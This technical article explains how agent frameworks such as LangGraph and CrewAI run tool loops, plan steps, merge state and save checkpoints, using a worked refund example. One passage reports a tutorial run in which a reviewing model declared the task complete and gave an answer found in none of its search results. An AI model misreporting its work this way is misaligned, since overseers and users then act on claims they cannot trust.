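# AI agent frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI: planning, tool calls and human approval of irreversible actions

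## What agent frameworks are and how they run a task

An AI agent framework is a software library that lets a language model work towards a goal over many steps by calling outside programs. The library repeatedly prompts the model and acts on its answers, connects the outside programs, and keeps track of what has happened so far. LangGraph, from LangChain, and CrewAI, from a company of the same name, are two open-source frameworks. Developers use them to build software such as research assistants, business automations and customer support agents. A support agent may take actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending money or writing to customers, so the frameworks can pause a run until a person approves the next step.

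### The loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Suppose a support desk tells it, "Customer 4471 was charged twice; refund the duplicate €480 and email her." The model can write a decent apology, and may even write that the refund is on its way, but it cannot issue the refund. It also cannot tell which charge is the duplicate, because it has no access to the payment records.

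An agent is the same model in a loop, with tools. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent may ask to have run, and this job needs three of them. `find_charges` reads the customer's payment history. `issue_refund` sends money back and `send_email` sends a message, so both of these change the world. The model itself runs none of them. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments, and the surrounding software carries the request out. The software then adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads on its next pass. In outline:

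```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + request
repeat up to 20 times:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply has no tool call: return reply
    result = run(reply.tool_call)
    context = context + reply + result
report that the run hit its step limit
```

LangChain's *LangGraph* (2024), the post that launched the framework, describes this as "running an LLM [large language model] in a for-loop". It presents the bare loop as the simplest kind of agent and also the most ambitious, because the model makes nearly every decision. Production versions add details, such as allowing several tool calls in one reply, but keep the same basic loop.

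Only the third line involves the model, and only the fifth touches anything outside the program. Between the two, the software has a proposed action that it has not yet carried out. A developer who wants a person to approve refunds puts the approval gate there, so the run pauses before the fifth line until someone decides. The limit in the second line guards against a model that keeps calling tools without making progress. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, mentions a maximum number of passes as a common stopping condition.

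Here is the refund request going once through the loop, with invented payment records.

| Pass | Model's reply | What the software does | Effect outside the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call `find_charges` for customer 4471 | Returns two charges of €480, A and B, four minutes apart | None |
| 2 | Call `issue_refund` for charge B, €480 | Sends the refund and returns a confirmation | €480 goes back to the customer |
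| 3 | Call `send_email` with a short apology | Sends the email and returns "sent" | The customer has a written promise |
| 4 | "Refunded charge B and emailed the customer." | Finds no tool call and ends the run | None |

None of those seven lines checks whether the refund is correct. If A and B were two genuine orders with the same price, the loop would still refund B. The third pass also depends on the result of the second. If the payment provider had returned an error, the loop would have added it to the context, and the model should then have written a different email or tried again. Anthropic stresses that at each step the agent needs "ground truth" from its environment, such as the result of a tool call, to judge its progress. The loop gives the model the error message but doesn't ensure that the model uses it properly.

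### Model, framework and application

When a support agent refunds the wrong charge, it helps to know whether the model, the framework or the application failed. The model picks the charge. The framework runs the loop, passes the call to the tool and keeps the record of the run. The application consists of what the company supplies, which is the code inside `issue_refund`, the instructions to the model, the password for the payment system and the rules on who gets a refund. If `issue_refund` accepts any amount for any customer, the fault is in the application, and changing frameworks will not fix it.

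The layers are fairly easy to separate. Runkle (2025), in *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*, shows an agent that takes a handful of lines to set up. The developer gives a model name, a list of tools and a sentence of instructions. Switching models can mean changing one string.

Anthropic's view is that frameworks add less than one might expect. They simplify the routine work of calling models, defining tools and chaining calls, but they also put layers between the developer and the text sent to the model, which makes faults harder to find. Anthropic advises starting with direct calls to a model, and reports that wrong assumptions about a framework's internals are a common source of customer error. Anthropic sells those direct calls, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but Runkle reports a similar complaint from LangChain's own users, who had told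 the company for three years that its abstractions were sometimes too heavy and that they wanted more control over the loop.

The better argument for a framework is that it supplies what the seven-line loop lacks. The loop keeps its state only in the memory of one running program. If the server restarts after the refund and before the email, the program loses its only record that the money went out. And if the supervisor who must approve the refund has gone home, the half-finished task has to be saved until morning. Most of the features Runkle lists for LangGraph 1.0 address these situations: runs that resume where they stopped after a restart, approval processes that last several days, and pauses for human review. A team whose agent issues refunds needs these features, whether it uses a framework or writes them itself, and they are a good deal harder to write than the loop. If the agent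 only reads and summarises documents, the team may need none of them.

### Workflows and agents

People use the word "agent" loosely. In *Building effective agents*, a blog note on the Anthropic guide of the same name, Willison complains that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition, and he praises the guide for defining it and keeping to that definition. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code sets the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

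A refund workflow might begin with the model sorting incoming messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, which is one of Anthropic's examples. For a refund request, ordinary code then fetches the charges and looks for two of the same amount on the same day. It refunds the later one if it finds a pair, and has the model write the email. The model cannot skip the lookup or issue a second refund, because the code controls both steps.

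The agent version gives the model all three tools and lets it choose the sequence in which to use them. This helps when a request doesn't fit the usual pattern. Suppose customer 4471 adds that one of the charges might be for her brother's order, or that she no longer uses the email address on file. The workflow has no branch for either case, but an agent can search again or ask her a question before acting.

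For plain duplicate charges, the workflow is the better design because it is cheaper and more predictable and has fewer ways to go wrong. Anthropic's general advice is to use the simplest thing that works and keep agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps. Anthropic also warns that agents cost more to run and that their errors can compound.

Many systems mix the two. LangChain found that companies putting agents into production often wanted more control than the bare loop gave them, such as the ability to force a particular tool call at the start. With LangGraph, a developer can make `find_charges` the fixed first step and let the model choose the steps after it. CrewAI offers the two styles as crews, which are teams of agents that divide a job among themselves, and flows, in which the developer sets the path.

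### From ReAct to the current versions

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the loop its best-known early form. They showed Google's PaLM-540B model a few worked examples that repeated a sequence of written thought, action and result, and the model continued the pattern. For questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, it had three actions: search for an article, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. Its thoughts had no outside effect but stayed in the context, where later steps could use them.

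On those questions the method did not raise accuracy much. ReAct got 27.4% right, against 25.7% for the same set-up without written thoughts, and reasoning with no access to Wikipedia did slightly better than either at 29.4%. In a sample of wrong answers that the researchers checked by hand, invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of ReAct's. Nearly half of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and a frequent one was repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% came from searches that turned up nothing useful. The gains were much larger on tasks that required action. ReAct beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points in a text game set in a household and by 10 in a simulated online shop. These scores come from a 2022 model and don't show what agents can do now. Agents still use almost the same loop and still cap its length, which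 the researchers limited to seven steps for the Wikipedia questions.

Harrison Chase launched LangChain as an open-source project in October 2022, and João Moura released the first version of CrewAI in December 2023. LangGraph followed in January 2024 to allow loops. LangChain's "chains" of model calls passed each step's output to the next and could not return to an earlier step. LangGraph's launch post gives the example of a program that searches for documents and then answers from them. If the search finds nothing useful, a chain answers anyway, whereas a loop lets the model notice the poor results and try a better query. Developers using LangGraph describe a run as a graph of steps, in which arrows can lead back to earlier steps.

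LangGraph began as a module on top of LangChain. When both reached version 1.0 in October 2025, the new standard way of building a LangChain agent ran on LangGraph. CrewAI presents itself as independent of both, and its project description, *Fast and Flexible Multi-Agent Automation Framework*, criticises LangGraph for "tight coupling with LangChain". LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026), the listing for the current package, indicates that developers can use LangGraph without LangChain. Both claims have some basis, because the listing also shows that LangGraph still requires `langchain-core`, the library of basic parts that LangGraph and LangChain share.

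The main alternatives in late 2026 come from three large companies. OpenAI (2026) describes its Agents SDK as a lightweight framework that also works with other companies' models. Microsoft (2026) merged two older projects, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, into its Agent Framework. Google (2026) offers the Agent Development Kit (ADK). All three can pause for human approval.

| Framework | First release | Latest version, early December 2026 |
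|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | December 2023 | 1.15.37 |
| LangGraph | January 2024 | 1.2.24 (20 November) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | March 2025 | 0.26.0 (24 November) |
| Google ADK | March 2025 | 2.15.1 (25 November) |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | October 2025 | 1.26.0 (12 November) |

Other frameworks have adopted LangGraph's central idea of running a task as a graph of steps, so a developer who understands one of these frameworks will find much of the others familiar. Microsoft's framework includes a graph-based workflow engine, and Google's *Welcome to ADK 2.0* (2026) describes a move in May 2026 from a hierarchy of agents to a graph in which agents, tools and functions are all steps.

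The details change quickly, however. LangChain published LangGraph 1.2.0 on 12 May 2026 and another 24 versions by 20 November. It has promised no breaking changes before version 2.0, but tutorials from before October 2025 often build agents with the function `create_react_agent`, which LangChain deprecated in version 1.0 in favour of `create_agent`.

### Two meanings of "checkpoint"

The word "checkpoint" has two meanings across these projects. In LangGraph, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state, meaning the data the run carries from step to step. LangChain's *LangGraph v0.2.0* release notes describe "checkpointers", components that manage this saved state. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) uses the word in the same way, for resuming a run or branching off a new one, and so does Microsoft, for long processes that have to survive an interruption. In Anthropic's guide, however, agents "pause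 for human feedback at checkpoints". Saved state and pauses for feedback often occur together, because a run that waits overnight for a supervisor needs saved state to resume from, but software can also save its state after every step without ever asking for permission. From here on, a checkpoint is always saved state, and a point where a run stops until a person decides is an approval gate.

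## How an agent breaks a goal into steps

The support desk asked for two actions, a refund and an email, but the job takes three tool calls because the agent must first identify the duplicate charge. Here, planning means working out that missing step and putting all three in order. A model can plan one step at a time, plan every step before any tool runs, or plan up front and revise as results come in. The choice affects how many model calls the run needs and how soon the agent can react to an unexpected result.

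### One step at a time

In the ReAct loop, any planning happens in the thoughts that the model writes between actions, because the loop has no planning stage. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the model used these thoughts to split a goal into parts, keep track of the finished parts and revise its plan when something unexpected happened.

In the refund example, the agent's first thought might be "I need to see the charges before I can refund one", so it calls `find_charges`. The refund and the email then follow as in the run traced earlier. The run takes four model calls, one for each of the three tool calls and one for the closing answer. Each call has a longer context than the one before, but the agent can adapt after every result.

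LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) criticizes ReAct for not forcing the model to think past the next action. Suppose customer 4471 wants a refund and also wants to close her account. If the agent closes the account first, it may no longer be able to send the refund.

Step-by-step agents also get stuck repeating actions. This was a common failure in the original ReAct experiments, and some newer models still have the problem. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, ran Gemini-3-Flash one step at a time on questions that need several Wikipedia searches. In 45.5% of cases, it made at least one call identical to an earlier one. Repeating a call to `issue_refund` could pay the customer twice, while repeating a search only wastes a little money.

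It is also unclear how much the thoughts contributed to planning in the original experiments. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains on household tasks to the prompt's worked examples, which closely resembled the tasks. Even swapping in synonyms affected the results. Agents built with LangChain's `create_agent` need no worked examples, so this criticism applies more to the 2022 evidence than to today's loop.

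### The whole plan first

A planner can instead write out every step before any tool runs. For the refund, the plan might look like this:

```
charges   = find_charges(customer 4471)
duplicate = ask_model("Which charge is the duplicate?", charges)
receipt   = issue_refund(duplicate, 480)
sent      = send_email(4471, "We have refunded your duplicate charge of €480.")
```

The names on the left let a later step use an earlier result without another call to the planner. This idea comes from ReWOO (reasoning without observations), which LangChain added to its LangGraph examples in February 2024. With this design, the refund takes three model calls: one to make the plan, one to pick the duplicate and one to write the closing answer. LangChain listed speed and cost among the advantages, and argued that results could also improve because the planner has to reason through the whole task.

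In its plain form, this method never changes the plan during a run, which is a serious problem when the steps move money. The planner wrote the email before anyone knew whether the refund would succeed. If `issue_refund` returns an error and the software continues, the customer still receives an email promising the refund. If the two charges turn out to be separate orders, the second line still prompts the model to identify the duplicate, and the model may well name one.

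Stopping at the first error and asking for a new plan prevents the false email, but it doesn't help with the two genuine orders because the lookup succeeded without an error. A fixed plan does have one security advantage, which is that text the agent reads later cannot add steps to it.

### Plans as dependency graphs

A numbered list puts all steps in sequence, even those that don't depend on each other. A dependency graph records which steps need which results, so software can start each step as soon as its inputs are ready. In LLMCompiler, another design that LangChain implemented, the planner gives each task a tool, arguments and a list of the tasks it depends on. Once the tasks have run, a model call either produces the answer or triggers more planning. The LLMCompiler paper claims a 3.6-fold speed-up.

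Otani and colleagues measure the shape of such a graph by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of calls in the longest chain where each call depends on the one before, and breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth. The refund has three calls in a chain of three, so its breadth is 1 and running calls in parallel saves no time. If the agent must also check whether one charge belongs to her brother's order, the two lookups can run in parallel, which gives four calls, a depth of three and a breadth of 4/3.

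Wei's *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a software repair with two searches, two possible fixes, tests and documentation. The repair would take 11 turns in an ordinary loop and 6 rounds in a graph, if the planner spots every chance to work in parallel. In Wei's design, each version of the plan stays fixed while it runs, so that an auditor can later tell which plan governed which action. When a step fails, the agent retries it, then tries a local repair, and makes a new plan only if both fail. Wei hasn't built or tested the design. Of the 70 open-source agent projects Wei surveyed, 42 used the ordinary loop.

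Graphs also introduce a new kind of mistake. If the planner doesn't record that the email depends on the refund, the software will follow the graph and run both at once, and the customer may hear about a refund that then fails.

LangGraph's `Send` feature starts a separate worker for each subtask so that they can run in parallel. LangChain's *Workflows and agents* shows a planner that lists the sections of a report, a separate worker that writes each section, and a last step that joins them. This works well when the subtasks don't depend on each other.

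### Planning with review and replanning

The third method writes a plan, carries out a step, and then looks at the plan again. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute* tutorial builds it as a LangGraph graph with three nodes. Here is the same structure with names suited to the refund:

```python
graph = StateGraph(RefundState)
graph.add_node("plan", write_plan)
graph.add_node("work", do_next_step)
graph.add_node("review", revise_or_answer)
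graph.add_edge(START, "plan")
graph.add_edge("plan", "work")
graph.add_edge("work", "review")
graph.add_conditional_edges("review", work_or_end)
app = graph.compile()
```

`RefundState` holds the request, the remaining steps, the finished steps with their results, and the final answer. The first three edges fix the order in which the nodes run. The last edge is conditional. `work_or_end` sends the run back to `work` if steps remain, and ends it once the state contains an answer.

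For the refund, `write_plan` produces three steps: find the charges, refund the duplicate, and email the customer. The worker, a small ReAct agent, carries out the first step. The reviewing model then receives the request, the old plan and the result, and rewrites the remaining steps as "refund charge B, €480" and "email customer 4471". The tutorial's worker receives the current plan but not the earlier results, so a step left as "refund the duplicate" wouldn't identify which charge to refund.

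This version can adapt after every step, but how well it adapts depends on the reviewer. LangChain's prompt tells the reviewer to leave out completed steps, but no code checks that it has, so if the reviewer puts the refund back on the list, the agent will issue a second one.

The tutorial's own sample run, with 2024 models, failed differently. The task was to find the home town of the 2024 Australian Open winner. The worker found the winner, Jannik Sinner, but not the town. The reviewer then assigned it the step of checking Sinner's official profile, and repeated that step three more times in slightly different words. The worker could search but had no tool for opening a page, and although the plan changed after every step, it never got around this limit. After six steps the reviewer reported that the necessary work was complete and gave the town as Innichen, a name that appears in none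 of the six recorded results.

Replanning can help when the agent starts out knowing little. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed more of their subgoals after one round of replanning, even though the share of plan steps that matched human plans fell from 79.6% to 65.0%. The new plans used what the agents had found while exploring.

Experiments disagree about how often to replan. *PilotRL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. Success fell by about 15% when the agent updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. The model had been trained with an update at every step, which probably favored that schedule in the test. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested agents that work with a partner and replan only when the partner acts contrary to their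 expectations. In one setting, this approach used 2 replans per episode and earned a reward of 1,533, while replanning every ten steps used 43 and earned 1,490.

Frequent replanning also takes more computation as a run goes on, because each replan has to take in the accumulated context. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes replans becoming slower and less predictable as that context grows. For the refund, a sensible rule would be to replan only if the lookup shows anything other than one clear duplicate.

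### How CrewAI plans

CrewAI has this third method built in. A developer turns it on by giving an agent a `PlanningConfig`, and the agent then works in this order:

1. Plan. A model writes the steps and marks the plan as ready or not.
2. Refine. If the plan isn't ready, the model revises it until it is, or until it runs out of attempts.
3. Execute. Each step becomes a to-do item with its own tool loop. For the refund, there would be one item each for the lookup, the refund and the email.
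4. Observe. The agent checks the result of the step. A setting called `reasoning_effort` controls how thoroughly, and at the default level, "medium", a model call reviews every step.
5. Replan. If a step has failed, or the plan no longer fits, the agent may write a new plan. This too depends on `reasoning_effort`.
6. Answer. The agent builds its reply from the step results.

The default limits are looser than they look.

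| Limit | Default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a plan | 20 | The prompt asks for this limit, but CrewAI does not enforce it on the plan that comes back |
| Model iterations per step | 15 | A step can use all 15 and still not do its job |
| Full replans | 3 | After the third, the agent finalises its answer even if the goal is unmet |
| Planning attempts | None | The planner can go on refining, at the cost of more model calls |
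| Time per step | None | If the developer sets one, a call already running continues, and CrewAI does not mark the overdue step as failed |

A 20-step plan can take up to 300 model iterations before any reviews or replans, and a plan that exceeds 20 steps can take more. A developer who wants a firm limit on the number of steps has to count them in separate code.

If an error occurs while the agent is planning, CrewAI logs it and the agent runs the task without a plan. A stray curly brace in a custom planning prompt is enough to cause this. The agent also falls back to its ordinary loop if the plan is still not ready after the last allowed attempt, or if the planning model can't return structured steps. This is reasonable for a research summary but riskier for refunds, because the agent still has `issue_refund` and may use it without the reviews the developer expected. A company that has someone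 approve the plan first would need to block the run when no plan exists.

CrewAI's other kind of planning covers a whole crew. Before the crew starts, a separate planner reads all the crew's information and writes a plan for each task, which CrewAI adds to that task's description. The plan is then only text in the prompt, whereas in agent planning it stays in the agent's execution state and the software works through it item by item. Crew planning is separate from deciding which agent does which task, which a manager agent can do.

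An older version of CrewAI's *Planning* guide gives an example of such a plan, for a task to research language models and return ten bullet points. The planner wrote six steps, including a search for the latest papers, but listed no tools for the task or the agent. An agent without a search tool could only pretend to carry out that search.

The setting `planning=True` has different effects on a crew and on a single agent. On a crew, it turns on crew planning, which uses OpenAI's `gpt-6-luna` by default and so needs an OpenAI key even if the agents use other companies' models. On a single agent, it turns on a light form of agent planning, with one planning attempt and no model review after each step.

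### Model calls for one refund

The following counts assume that nothing fails, the first plan is ready to use, and CrewAI's final answer takes one call. They also assume that a step with its own tool loop takes two calls, one to request the tool and one to report the result.

| Method | Planning | Steps | Reviews | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
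| Fixed plan with exact tool calls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| LangGraph planner, as in the tutorial | 1 | 6 | 3 | in the last review | 10 |
| CrewAI agent planning, default effort | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| CrewAI agent with `planning=True` | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Planning can cost slightly less than ReAct or nearly three times as much, depending on how much the plan leaves to be decided. Software can run exact tool calls directly, but an instruction such as "refund the duplicate" needs a model to carry it out.

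CrewAI uses its seven extra calls to make a plan, run a separate loop for each step and carry out three reviews. The reviews come after the steps, so if the agent refunds the wrong charge, a review can detect the mistake only after the €480 has gone. Reviews therefore can't replace an approval gate before the refund.

### Task lists that the agent edits

A lighter option keeps the ordinary loop and gives the model a to-do list. LangChain's `TodoListMiddleware` adds a tool called `write_todos` and instructions on when to use it. Each item has a description and a status of pending, in progress or completed. LangChain allows only one call per model turn because each call replaces the entire list, and two at once would leave it unclear which list to use.

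For the refund, the model might write a three-item list and call `find_charges` in the same turn. It then updates the list as it works, and can add an item such as "ask whether charge B is her brother's" if the lookup returns something unexpected. If it makes these updates in the same turns as its other tool calls, the run still takes four or five model calls. This approach is less reliable because the list is only the model's own notes. The model can mark the refund as completed when it never went through, or send the email while the refund is still pending.

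Some developers have switched to this approach from separate planners. One reports in a LangChain forum thread, *What is the best way to implement Plan and Execute with LangChain*, that the two worked about equally well, but that the to-do list was faster in a multi-agent system because it required fewer model calls. This is one person's experience, without measurements, but it is consistent with the counts above.

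### Experiments on planning ahead

In the best-controlled comparison, Otani and colleagues gave four models about 3,000 questions from five datasets to answer by querying a knowledge base or searching Wikipedia. One version of the agent chose one tool call at a time, while the other wrote a complete plan of exact tool calls and replanned only when a call failed. The prompts, tools and worked examples were otherwise the same.

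The full-plan and step-by-step versions were within four percentage points of each other in accuracy in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-5-mini answered 90.1% of the questions in one dataset correctly with a full plan and 91.2% step by step. The step-by-step version used 97,239 input tokens (chunks of text a model processes) per question, compared with 21,144 for the full plan. Across all the combinations, choosing step by step used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as making a full plan.

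Gemini-3-Flash accounts for two of the three exceptions. It scored 15 and 17 points higher with a full plan on two of the datasets, and the researchers connect this with its tendency to repeat failed calls. In the third exception, Qwen3-235B scored 10 points higher working step by step on the Wikipedia questions.

These results favour planning ahead, but the tasks suited it. The tools only read data, and a failed call was easy to recognise because it returned nothing valid. A refund of the wrong charge is harder to recognise as a mistake, because the call still returns a valid confirmation.

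*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four benchmarks: household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), and two sets of web tasks (WebArena and Mind2Web). It compared ReAct with an agent that had a plan in its prompt, and with software that enforced a plan in one of four ways. The table gives the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed.

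| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 | 5.8 |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 | 3.8 |
| Enforced: fixed plan | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Enforced: plan revised after each step | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 5.3 |
| Enforced: subgoals handed to workers | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 | 4.1 |
| Enforced: several plans tried, best run kept | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |

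Putting a plan in the prompt helped little, which is discouraging for CrewAI's crew planning. One reason may be that agents often didn't follow the plan. On ALFWorld, SWE-bench and Mind2Web, they completed the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they did so in 37% to 50% of runs with four or five steps, but 5% to 21% with six or seven. These figures are rough, because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed with each other no better. Departing from the plan isn't always a mistake. A judging model's rating of a plan had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded.

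The gain from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld comes from trying several plans and keeping the best run. This works in a game that the software can restart, but an agent issuing refunds this way would pay the customer once per attempt. Part of the gain comes from having more tries, since the method that hands subgoals to workers reached 96% with three retries. The methods a refund agent could use more easily, a fixed plan or one revised after each step, helped on ALFWorld, made little difference on SWE-bench and did worse than ReAct on WebArena.

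### Stronger models and explicit planners

Models have become much better at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on newly generated planning problems and checked every plan with a validation program. The best models rivalled specialised planning software and could write valid plans of several hundred steps, but they did worse when the researchers replaced meaningful names with arbitrary symbols. A support agent's task is different because the agent has to find out most of the facts, such as which charge is the duplicate, after it has started.

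Models that reason at length before answering may already do much of what a separate planner does. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) assumes this and excludes such models on the grounds that they "internalise part of what these methods externalise".

Results from Oota and colleagues suggest that models gain less from a plan the better they do without one. On ALFWorld, an enforced fixed plan raised Gemma-4-26B from 11% to 52%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 44% to 56%, and Qwen3.6-35B only from 54% to 55%. The pattern was similar on SWE-bench, where the two weaker models, Gemma and Qwen, gained about 12 points and DeepSeek lost slightly. Very weak models may not benefit at first, however. In *HiPER* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 8.3% on ALFWorld with ReAct prompts and 2.9% with prompts to plan and then execute. Planning scored higher only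 after the researchers had trained the model to work that way.

The frameworks seem to be moving toward making planning optional. In October 2025, LangChain described the to-do list as a built-in part of Deep Agents, its library for long and complex tasks. By mid-2026, it listed task planning in Deep Agents as optional. CrewAI leaves planning off unless the developer turns it on.

Stronger models have probably reduced the need for a separate planner, at least on short tasks. Some need remains, since Gemini-3-Flash still made repeated calls, and neither Otani's group nor Oota's tested the largest commercial models. For a three-step refund, the plain loop is the better starting point. If a team suspects its agent is losing track of longer requests, it can run old ones against a test copy of the payment system, with and without a planner, and count the wrong refunds.

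## How LangGraph runs and saves a task

LangGraph can run any of these planning methods because it represents each one as a graph of steps. It can also save a run's state along the way, which the seven-line loop could not do. But the developer has to define the steps and the data that passes between them.

### State, nodes and edges

The state consists of named fields. A node is a function that reads the state and returns changes to some of those fields. Edges are fixed or conditional, as in the planner graph. A conditional edge uses a routing function, such as `work_or_end`, to determine the next node.

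Here is the refund as a graph of five nodes, without the code inside each node. It adds a lookup of the customer's orders so the model can distinguish a duplicate charge from two genuine purchases.

```python
class RefundState(TypedDict):
    customer: int
    searches: int
    charges: list[str]
    orders: list[str]
    duplicate: str
    refund_id: str
    log: Annotated[list[str], operator.add]

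def next_step(state):
    if state["duplicate"]:
        return "refund"
    if state["searches"] < 2:
        return "find_charges"    # search further back
    return END                   # leave it to a person

graph = StateGraph(RefundState)
for node in (find_charges, find_orders, decide, refund, email):
    graph.add_node(node)
graph.add_edge(START, "find_charges")
graph.add_edge(START, "find_orders")
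graph.add_edge("find_charges", "decide")
graph.add_edge("find_orders", "decide")
graph.add_conditional_edges("decide", next_step)
graph.add_edge("refund", "email")
graph.add_edge("email", END)
app = graph.compile(checkpointer=saver)
```

In this version, the model's only choice is which charge to identify as the duplicate in `decide`. Code determines everything else, so this is a workflow. A developer can instead build an agent from two nodes, with the run alternating between one that calls the model and one that runs the tools.

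LangGraph doesn't enforce the types declared in `RefundState` at run time. A node can put text in `customer`, for example, even though `TypedDict` declares it as a number. Developers who want a run-time check can define the state with the validation library Pydantic, although LangChain notes that this checks a node's input but not its output.

A routing function also gives less protection if a fixed edge leaves the same node. Suppose the developer forgot to delete a fixed edge from `decide` to `refund` that was in an earlier version of the graph. LangChain warns that mixing the two kinds of edge can run both paths, so the refund could go out even though `next_step` had routed the run to its end.

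### Merging updates

Each field has a reducer, a rule that combines the current value with a node's update. The default reducer replaces the old value with the new one. The `log` field instead uses `operator.add`, which joins lists, so a node that returns `["refunded B"]` appends that line to the log.

Reducers matter most when nodes run in parallel. Both lookups write to `log` at the same time, and the reducer keeps both entries, though LangGraph doesn't guarantee their order. If both wrote to a field with the default rule, which keeps only the new value, LangGraph would have no way to choose between the two and would stop with an error. LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* explains this error.

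For conversations, LangGraph supplies a reducer called `add_messages`. It appends new messages but replaces an old message if the new one has the same ID. If a supervisor corrects a draft email under the same ID, the correction replaces the draft. With `operator.add`, the model would receive both versions.

### Loops in the graph

LangChain created LangGraph to allow loops, in which a run returns to an earlier step. In the refund graph, for example, if `decide` finds no duplicate among the recent charges, `next_step` sends the run back to `find_charges` for a wider search. People sometimes wrongly describe LangGraph's graphs as directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs, which cannot contain loops.

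*Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph in which a model writes a database query at one node and another node checks it. If the query fails the check or fails when run, the graph returns to the writing node with the error message. This repeats until the query works or the allowed attempts run out.

Wei proposed the acyclic design found in the literature, and it is not LangGraph's design. According to LangChain, the developer fixes LangGraph's nodes and edges when building the graph, although Wei describes them as changeable during a run. Only the path through the graph and the number of parallel `Send` workers vary during a run.

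LangGraph limits the number of steps in a run because loops can go on forever. The default limit has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4, so an agent that alternates between a model node and a tool node could make about 5,000 rounds of tool calls before reaching it. The refund graph therefore needs its own limit, the `searches < 2` test. A developer can also set a lower `recursion_limit` for each run.

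### Running in rounds

LangGraph runs a graph in rounds, which LangChain calls super-steps. The idea comes from Pregel, Google's system for processing very large graphs. Malewicz, Austern and colleagues (2010), in *Pregel*, describe a program as a sequence of iterations in which each point of the graph can receive messages from the iteration before. A round in LangGraph has three phases:

1. LangGraph works out which nodes should run, based on the previous round.
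2. It runs them all in parallel. None of them can see changes that the others make during the round.
3. Once they have all finished, it applies their changes to the state through the reducers.

The run ends when no node is left to run. For the refund, it goes like this:

| Round | Nodes that run | Changes to the state | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | None | `customer` = 4471, `searches` = 0 | `find_charges`, `find_orders` |
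| 1 | `find_charges`, `find_orders` | `charges` = A and B, €480 each; `orders` = one order for €480; `searches` = 1; two log lines | `decide` |
| 2 | `decide` | `duplicate` = B; one log line | `refund` |
| 3 | `refund` | `refund_id` = R-17; one log line | `email` |
| 4 | `email` | One log line | None |

If `find_orders` fails in round 1, the whole round fails. LangChain's *How to create branches for parallel node execution* explains that LangGraph then applies none of the round's updates, even those from nodes that succeeded. The state still has no charges, and `decide` doesn't run with incomplete data. If saving is turned on, LangGraph keeps the output of `find_charges` separately, so a resumed run needs to repeat only `find_orders`.

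This all-or-nothing rule covers only the state. If a developer ran `refund` and `email` in parallel and the refund failed, LangGraph would discard the round's updates, but the customer would already have the email.

Rounds can also make a node run more often than the developer expects. Atomic Object's *LangGraph's Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think* presents three small graphs, and in one of them the final node runs twice. This could happen here if the order lookup needed two steps, `find_account` and then `find_orders`. `decide` would run in round 2, once the charges arrived, and again in round 3, once the orders arrived. If it named charge B both times, `refund` would run in round 3 and again in round 4. LangGraph lets the developer prevent this by deferring `decide` until all other pending work has finished.

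### What LangGraph saves

A graph needs a checkpointer to save its state. The developer supplies one when compiling the graph, as in the last line of the refund code. LangGraph then writes a checkpoint at the end of every round. The refund run produces six checkpoints: an empty one at the start, one with the input, and one after each of the four rounds.

According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, each checkpoint contains the value of every field, the names of the nodes due to run next, the time, a step number and a link to the previous checkpoint. It also records errors and any interrupts, which are pauses in which a run waits for outside input. After round 3, the refund's checkpoint includes `refund_id` = R-17 and lists `email` as the next node.

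A checkpoint contains the framework's own state, but not files or running programs. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which examines how 12 agent systems save and restore their runs, finds that this is true of both LangGraph and CrewAI. If `find_orders` downloaded an invoice to a temporary folder and stored only the file's location in the state, a new server would have the location but not the file.

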